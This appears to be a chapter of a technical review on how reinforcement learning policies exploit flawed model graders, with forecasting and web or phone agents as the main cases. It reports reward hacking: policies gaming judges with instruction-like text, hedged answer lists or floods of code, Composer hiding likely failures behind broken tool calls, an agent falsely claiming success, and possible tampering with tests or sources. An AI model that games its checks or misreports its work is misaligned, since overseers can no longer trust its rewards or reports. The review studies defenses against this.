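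Panels can still be worthwhile when judges share mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of judge and prompt for checking product data amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that its ten judges amounted to about 3.5 independent votes, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain their shared errors.

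Voting also works poorly on any subject where each judge is often wrong, even when their errors are uncorrelated. In the contract example, three resolvers that each independently missed 40% of the wins would still miss 35% by majority vote. If each judge is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the result worse. Five independent judges that each reject 80% of the right answers on a subject would together reject 94%.

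Yue and Vance's jury of five judges failed in this way, although overall it was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. At the strict setting, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the policies then refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had previously named correctly. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges compared also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, fewer than single judges that accepted as many wrong answers. The researchers did not train a policy with it.

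Judges from other families can therefore correct mistakes that only one model makes, such as misreading a page or inventing a fact, but they cannot supply a report that nobody published or correct an expectation that they all learned from similar training text. For contract questions, giving one resolver access to company filings would probably help more than adding four resolvers that search the same news sites.

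Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone cannot show how large their shared error is. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better, so disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share.

Contradictions can reveal some of the remaining shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept the claim and its opposite, they share at least one error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% false. The method misses errors that are consistent. For example, if a company won a contract, a resolver might answer that it didn't win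 and also confirm that it failed to win.

Measuring the remaining shared error requires an outside reference. A stronger model is a poor choice. If it shares the judges' error, the comparison won't reveal it, and if it makes its own errors, they will look like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab recommend two references that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. In forecasting, these could be an official database and a person who consults sources that the resolver did not search.

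## How training finds and exploits a grader's flaws

An answer matcher or outcome grader reads what the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write answers that trigger the judge's mistakes. This is reward hacking, or gaining reward through a flaw in the grading instead of by doing the task better.

Training makes any rewarded answer more likely, so the policy can learn to exploit a flaw without looking for one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the training objective depends only on how often the judge accepts an answer, so it treats right answers and wrongly accepted ones alike. Training reinforces a flaw only if the policy gives an answer that triggers it and the judge accepts that answer, so a flaw that the policy never triggers does no harm. Gupta and Joshi note that random errors give the policy nothing to learn, because no feature of an answer predicts them.

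### Predicting the first flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether these two rates predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. For a given kind of bad answer, they multiplied how often the untrained policy gives it by how often the judge accepts it, then by the number of answers per training step. The result is the "exposure", the number of bad answers of that kind expected to earn a reward in each step.

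For example, suppose a policy gives 256 answers per step. If 4% are of one kind and the judge accepts 30% of those, the exposure is about 3.1 (256 × 0.04 × 0.30). If 1% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge accepts the second kind of answer at three times the rate.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges compared its answers with the correct ones. The team studied 14 kinds of response that contain no solution, such as an unsupported claim to be correct, text posing as an instruction to the judge, or meaningless characters. The model almost never gave such responses on its own (19 times in 174,760), so the team fine-tuned it on examples of them. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and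 the team rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that how often the model gave each kind of response did not depend on how well it fooled the judge.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one flaw. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, identified the first flaw the policy exploited.

| Prediction | Correct, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|
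| Highest exposure | 12 |
| Highest acceptance rate | 6 |
| Most frequent in the policy's answers | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first flaw to take off did not rank highest on either rate alone. Exposure also predicted when a flaw took off. Each exploited flaw had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took off, so a flaw with twice the exposure took off in about half as many steps.

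A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned for grading, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original model in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had earlier found the same contrast between these two judges, and training against the fine-tuned one eventually collapsed. Accuracy tests use the answers that models normally give, so they can miss a judge's errors on very rare answers, which training can make common.

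Exposure predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with two planted flaws each, and exposure correctly predicted the first one every time. But in three of these runs, the other flaw had replaced it by the end. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, GRPO favors any other trick that the judge accepts more often than that one.

### Why hard problems are more vulnerable

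All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times.

The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers. When it divides by the standard deviation, an accepted answer in a group of eight counts for

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer counts for 2.47. If it accepts six, each counts for only 0.54. In the experiment, an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

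An exploit must also score higher than the policy's average answer for training to reinforce it. Suppose the judge accepts a meaningless response 40% of the time. Training makes that response more common if the judge accepts 20% of the policy's answers overall, but rarer if it accepts 65% of them.

Many forecasting projects leave out the division by the standard deviation, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. An accepted answer then counts for 1 − q, which is 0.80 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.35 when it accepts 65%. It therefore still counts more than twice as much on the harder problems. When judges give partial credit, leaving out the division also keeps small fluctuations in their scores from turning into large training signals. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on such scores, leaves it out for this reason.

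Free-text forecasting questions are hard in this sense. In one of Chandak and colleagues' experiments, the untrained policy got 19.3% of them right, about the same as the share of answers that judges accepted on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems. Training on forecasting questions could therefore plausibly lead a policy to exploit its grader, but Lyu and colleagues studied only mathematics.

It also gives little evidence about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. The policy was small, each run lasted only 300 steps, and the planted responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. In three control runs without planted responses, the policy did not exploit the grader. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference in their results.

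### Exploitation without planted flaws

In other experiments, policies found flaws that nobody had planted. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school math, with another small Qwen model as the judge. The judge was given the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. During the smaller policy's training, the judge's scores kept rising after accuracy on test problems had peaked, because the policy had learned to add stray formatting that made the judge score its responses too highly. The accuracy of the larger policy, which had 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% afterward.

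This judge had the same information as an answer matcher, so access to the right answer does not protect a weak judge from exploitation. The team also used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and that did not prevent it either.

Exploitation can be less obvious when the judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so a policy can gain a little from each criterion that the judge applies too generously. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but did not affect the rewards.

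Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met but that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
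| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. By the end, most of the apparent progress was credit the panel considered undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

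The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), treated something implied as if the policy had stated it (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%).

A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. Training made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. The researchers trained only one model per setting, and the panel may share some of the judges' mistakes.

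### Rubrics for forecasts

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) also used a rubric to train a 35-billion-parameter forecasting model, without using outcomes, in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The judge, GLM-5.2, grades the model's searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. It scores each stage between 0 and 1, or gives −1 for a serious violation such as inventing a fact.

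This method needs no resolver, so a wrong label cannot distort the policy's training. But the judge reads everything the policy writes, so the policy could get a higher reward by making its reasoning look careful without forecasting any better.

To test whether the policy had really improved, the team scored its forecasts against actual outcomes, which the reward never used. With the better of two training algorithms, rubric training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. The number of Polymarket forecasts on the right side of 50% fell by one, so the gain there came from better probabilities rather than from picking the right outcome more often.

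The rubric may not measure what makes a forecast accurate. Chai and colleagues checked 150 forecasts by other models and found that those with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but the same result could mean that these errors have little effect on the forecast. In that case, a policy could raise its rubric score by avoiding them without becoming more accurate.

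### Vague and multiple answers

An answer matcher's task is easier than a rubric judge's, because it only has to compare a short answer with the recorded outcome. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how well DeepSeek-V3's grades on math answers agreed with the correct grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when DeepSeek-V3 had the reference answer and 0.72 when it did not. But the model that wrote the answers was not being trained against the matcher.

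A policy in training might learn to give several answers at once, or one vague enough to cover several outcomes. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) documents the first behavior in a model trained to recognize emotions and name them in its own words. The scoring formula ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and made a match more likely, and the model learned to produce long lists. The scorer was a fixed formula, not a model, but a lenient answer matcher would create the same incentive. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers to short factual questions.

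These cases suggest a similar risk in forecasting. Suppose a policy gives Svyrydenko a 40% chance of becoming Ukraine's prime minister and another politician 25%. Under OpenForecaster's reward, naming only Svyrydenko with q = 0.4 gives an average reward of 0.56 (0.4 for accuracy plus 0.16 from the Brier formula). If the matcher accepts any list that contains the right name, naming both with q = 0.65 gives 1.07. Naming both gives a higher average reward as long as the matcher accepts more than about 62% of the lists that contain the right name.

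An answer like "a member of the current government" could score even higher, because it would cover many candidates. In both cases, the policy's probabilities could still look well calibrated in a test that uses the same matcher.

The policy would also be more likely to find this trick by chance than to find the meaningless responses in Lyu and colleagues' study, because people and models naturally hedge when they are unsure. If 2% of a policy's answers were hedged and the matcher accepted half of them, the exposure would be about 2.6 accepted hedges per 256 answers. In the main runs of the math study, policies exploited flaws with exposures as low as 1.92, though the threshold may differ in forecasting.

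Chandak and colleagues used a strict matcher for OpenForecaster and a different one for evaluation, and told the policy to answer in no more than a few words. They also manually checked grades for answers from both the untrained and the trained model, which would probably have revealed large-scale exploitation. Some of the few grades they considered wrong could still be due to exploitation on a small scale.

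Before training, a developer can estimate the exposure by counting how often the policy hedges and testing how many hedged answers the matcher accepts. The test should include lists that contain the right name, since a matcher that rejects wrong names may still accept these lists.

If the resolver isn't shown the forecast, the policy's wording, including any hedging, can't affect the verdict. But the resolver can still record wrong labels, and the policy can learn to predict them.

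### Better judges and stricter rules

A stronger judge greatly reduces exploitation, as the rubric experiment shows, but a small judge can also resist it. Lyu and colleagues tested xVerify, a judge with half a billion parameters that was built to compare answers. It accepted each of the 14 kinds of empty response on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never learned to exploit it. A general-purpose model with 35 billion parameters still accepted one kind.

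Developers can also add a rule that rejects a known trick. Lyu and colleagues did this in four runs, and the policy exploited another flaw in all of them. In two runs, they blocked the response that the judge accepted most often. This did not change which flaw the policy exploited first, because it was already learning to exploit a different one. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

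Other projects report more success with rules but measure the effect less precisely. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to overwhelm its judge with irrelevant code, which the developers stopped by adding a check on the style of its output. *Vero* (2026), on training models to reason about images, reports that strict written guidelines for the judge were enough. *AffectGPT-RL* adds a penalty for extra words. In one version, a list with three extra words keeps only a quarter of its reward. A forecasting project could similarly reject any answer that names more than one candidate.

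A grading rule works better if it tests for the skill developers want instead of blocking one trick. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that asked for a general rule to explain some labeled examples. Some models listed the examples instead, which was enough to pass a check that used only those examples. Of the 498 times this happened, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles.

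The researchers then trained two copies of the same model. They trained one on the lax check, and the gap between its reward and its score on a stricter test kept growing. They trained the other on the stricter test, which renamed the objects in each puzzle so that an answer that just listed the original examples would fail. That copy's gap stayed near zero. This approach needs a test that a shortcut cannot pass, which is easier to build for logic puzzles than for free-text answers.

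### Limiting how the policy changes

Another defense is to restrict the training rather than change the judge. The usual method is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with gradient regularization, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when their weights change slightly. They argue that exploits often depend on this sensitivity, because a minor change in formatting can turn a rejected answer into an accepted one.

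The table shows accuracy on the math test.

| Training | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restriction | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact check, no restriction | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Gradient regularization recovered most of the accuracy lost to exploitation, but both policies still did better with an exact check and no restriction. The method adds little to training time. In a related math experiment, it increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

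The researchers warn that the method may fail if a flaw is broad, and could even make exploitation worse. A matcher that accepts hedged answers in almost any wording might have such a flaw. None of these studies tested the method on forecasts.

### Hidden reference checks

Since none of these defenses is complete, developers need a way to notice exploitation during training. They cannot rely on the training reward for this. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

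A hidden reference check scores the policy's answers without affecting the reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and the gap between its grades and the training reward revealed that the policy was exploiting the training grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task that has an exact check and trains a policy against deliberately weakened versions of it. The exact check scores every rollout, so the gap between its scores and the reward is visible at every step.

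Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In every run, they were closest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could have used the gap between them to decide when to stop training.

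People can check free-text forecasts fairly quickly, because the outcome is already on record and they only have to compare two short answers. Checking 200 answers at each of ten checkpoints, at half a minute per answer, would take about 17 hours. The readers should see the matcher's grade only after giving their own. Their grades also need to stay out of the reward, because a policy trained on them could learn to exploit the readers' mistakes too.

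## When the trained model can change the evidence

A grader can compare a free-text forecast with an outcome already on record. When an agent buys groceries, answers a complaint or edits a file, no such record exists, because the agent's own actions produce the outcome. The agent also creates much of the evidence that the grader uses to judge the outcome.

### From forecasting to acting

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. One rollout would go roughly as follows:

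1. The agent searches the shop's website, compares products and clicks buttons. Some clicks change the shop's data, for example by adding a box to the cart.
2. Software records the screenshots, the actions and usually the agent's written reasoning.
3. The agent decides when to stop and writes a final message to the user.
4. An outcome grader reads some or all of this record and returns success or failure, which sets the reward.

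*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a run on a task like this. The agent put the cereal in the cart, told the user it had found the cheapest one, and stopped. The judge, built on GPT-4o, concluded that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal.

A resolver in a forecasting project reads news that other people wrote and normally never sees the forecast. But when a shopping agent is graded on a recording of its work, the agent writes the final message, chooses which pages appear in the screenshots and decides when the recording ends. If the shop declines the payment a minute later, the grader has no evidence of it. Even a complete and accurate record may not show whether the task succeeded. An order confirmation shows that the shop accepted the order, but the goods may still not arrive, and a customer whose complaint an agent has marked as resolved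 may write again the next day.

### How graders compare with people

Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. They then tested 12 model judges. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted had failed. The false-positive rate is the share of all failed runs that a judge accepts. For a GPT-4o judge on WebArena, one of the five sets, the published results imply a rate of about 24%.

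Some of these errors occurred because the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. The fixed rules that came with the tasks made the opposite error, marking 44% of the successful runs as failures. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent had put the name of a national park in a full sentence.

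*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders with human verdicts on two sets of web runs. In-house experts labeled the 140 runs in set A, and outside annotators labeled the 106 in set B.

| Grader | Model | False positives, A | False positives, B | False negatives, A | False negatives, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
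| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

Switching to a stronger model made the two older graders stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The team's Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. A separate step looks for side effects the user did not ask for, such as extra items in the cart.

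The team used set A while developing the verifier, so the 8% on set B is the better guide to its accuracy. Even that rate can make many rewards wrong when successes are rare. The published figures imply that only about 17% of the runs in set B succeeded, so more than a third of the runs that the Universal Verifier accepted had failed. For the original WebVoyager grader, the share was more than three-quarters.

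The human verdicts are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the outside annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57. Their agreement with the Universal Verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after they read its verdict and reasons. They changed about one in six of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier had found failures the annotators missed, though some annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. The team also reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had called successful, and considered eight to be failures. A grader's measured error rate therefore depends partly on how strictly people define success.

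### What inaccurate graders do to training

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader's accuracy on existing runs predicts how well it works as a reward. The researchers collected human verdicts on 931 phone-agent runs, and model judges were right on 76% to 91% of them. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on an emulated Android phone, using four different reward sources.

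| Source of reward | Agent's best success rate | Accuracy | Share of successes accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 54.6% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. But the gap between agents trained with the fixed rules and those trained with model judges is probably overstated, because the same rules also scored the final test. Agents trained on the rules had learned the test's exact criteria.

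GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures and rejected more successes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better. This fits the idea that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but the evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

A developer who wants fewer false positives can require more judges to agree. With six judging methods built on GPT-5-mini, requiring three votes to accept a run gave 90.0% precision and kept 93.3% of the successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but kept only 67.4% of them.

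### Exploits that developers saw in training

*Gaia2* describes an agent that learned to defeat its grader during training. Meta's researchers built a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps, so the agent had no contact with real users or accounts. In the search tasks, only the agent's message giving the user the answer counted toward success, and a model judge compared that message with the expected answer.

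During training, the agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. The code contained no answer, but it overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the message. The researchers added a check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

The agent exploited the one piece of evidence it could write freely, without falsifying the phone's records. The rest of the verifier is harder to fool because it compares each action that changes something on the phone with a list that people prepared, down to the exact email the agent should answer. *Gaia2* reports that this verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, while a model judge alone agreed on 72%. Only 53% of the runs that the model judge accepted were successes. The 450 runs came from various existing models, so the 98% does not show how well the verifier withstands an agent that trains against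 it.

Exploits have also appeared in training on real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the coding company Cursor trains its model Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. They do not say whether a model or a set of fixed rules turns the responses into rewards. They report two exploits:

- The developers discarded attempts in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, so those failures never counted.
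- Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to the code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost nothing for code it did not write.

Composer changed which of its attempts produced any evidence, and neither exploit required false evidence. Discarding unresolved forecasting questions causes a similar bias, but the policy can't influence which questions the developers discard. Cursor fixed the first exploit by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward for edits.

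In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this kind of training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The reward is based on the same kind of user behavior, so these figures are not independent evidence that the code improved.

### Users' replies as evidence

Other projects do have a model judge users' reactions, but the reactions were simulated or logged rather than live. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge reads the user's next message, or the result of a command, and scores the agent's previous step as +1, 0 or −1. For instance, a repeated question counts as a sign of dissatisfaction. The system can learn from people as they use it, but the experiments with personal agents used simulated users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues trained on logged conversations, with a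 reward model that takes each user's history into account.

A user's reply shows whether the user is satisfied at that moment. A customer who thanks an agent for promising a refund does not yet know whether the money will arrive. If the thanks earns a reward, training favors the promise whether or not the agent can keep it. Models already make such promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) reports that at least 31.5% of replies in its basic deployment test promised or claimed something the agent could not deliver, after subtracting its automatic checker's estimated false alarms.

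### Evidence the agent cannot easily change

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that it has finished, from "attested" evidence, such as a file that the grader opens after the run. Its grader can use an assertion to decide where to look, but it needs attested evidence to accept a requirement as met. If an agent reports that it has saved a note, the grader looks for the note in the phone's storage.

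Attested evidence differs in how much an agent can affect it, and some useful evidence appears only after the run.

| Evidence | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|
| Its own report | It can write anything |
| Screenshots and action history | It chooses what to open and when to stop, but normally cannot edit the recording |
| Application logs, files and databases | It changes them by doing the task, and can falsify them if it has write access |
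| Records that others keep, such as a bank or delivery company | It can affect them only through the transaction or by supplying false information |
| The user's next reply | It can reassure the user or leave out a problem |
| Later checks by people | It has little influence, unless the checkers rely on its own record |

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how little a grader can learn from the agent's report alone. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk and inserted faults into correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical. When the same model checked every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

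Real transactions are harder to judge than simulated ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a model judge with human reviewers on agents that handle transactions for real customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of the defects. The paper separates defects that are visible in a single turn of the conversation from those that depend on earlier turns.

Access to files and databases helps a judge avoid false positives. Measured against the checking programs built into three test environments, VeriCUA's false-positive rates were 7.7%, 13.9% and 5.4%, compared with 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% for a judge that only read the recording. VeriCUA also left between 18% and 30% of runs undecided and counted them as failures, which lowers the false-positive rate but also rejects some real successes. On recordings with human labels, where it could not inspect the machine, its advantage was smaller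 (87.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the next-best grader).

Developers can also have the agent collect the evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, which trains agents to complete a task and take screenshots that prove they did, so that a small judge can check a few images instead of the whole run. But this gives the agent more control over what the judge sees. A genuine screenshot would mislead the judge if the agent took it just before an error message appeared.

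Bank records and later human checks are the most trustworthy sources in the table, but they are slow. Cursor gets its users' feedback within an hour, whereas a delivery takes days. A developer could reward the agent on quick evidence and use the slow evidence as a hidden check on a random sample of runs.

### Tampering with the grader or its sources

An agent with enough access could change how its work is graded. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers deliberately let the model edit the environment that tests its code, so it could earn a high score with a wrong solution. They stress that production systems don't usually allow this, and that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than changing its internal workings.

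A forecasting agent that can publish on the web could tamper with the sources that a resolver reads. The search agents in *EchoSpec* often missed the primary source when many pages repeated a conflicting claim, so a policy that could post such pages might change its own label. Likewise, a policy that learns from market prices and can also trade could push the price of a thinly traded market toward its forecast. These risks are inferred from the incentives, not from training runs. The simplest protection is to let a forecasting policy read the web but not post, edit or trade.

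### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also influence the event itself. The reward can then encourage the wrong behavior even if the resolver never sees the forecast and records the outcome correctly.

Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the published probability is 0%, few depositors worry and the actual chance of a run is 10%. If it is 100%, many withdraw their money and the actual chance is 95%. Between these points, the actual chance rises linearly with the published probability.

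| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

A forecast of 67% is the only one that matches the probability of a bank run it produces, but it scores worst of the three. The model scores best by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes one almost certain. The Brier score is proper only if the forecast does not affect the event. Here it also rewards the model for making the outcome more predictable.

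Other forecasts make themselves wrong. Suppose a shop restocks whenever the model gives a shortage more than a 50% chance, and restocking reduces the true chance from 90% to 10%. No forecast can then match the true chance. The model scores best by forecasting 50%, but the shop does not restock at that forecast, so the true chance is 90%.

GRPO probably weakens the incentive to cause events, because it compares rollouts on the same question, which all share one outcome. If a published forecast makes a bank run more likely, every rollout that predicted a run scores better, so the published one gains less of an advantage. This protection is incomplete, and it does not apply to methods that reward each forecast on its own.

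The danger is still inferred from the model's incentives. Training on past events cannot produce it because the model cannot change what has already happened. It becomes possible when a model learns from live events and people act on its forecasts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related effect in ordinary use, where people change their requests in response to a model's earlier replies, which changes the data developers later use to evaluate it.

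Developers who train on live events can avoid the problem by keeping the forecasts private until the outcome is known. If they want to publish some forecasts earlier, they can leave the questions those forecasts cover out of training. They should choose these questions before the model answers, so that its forecasts do not determine which questions count toward its reward.
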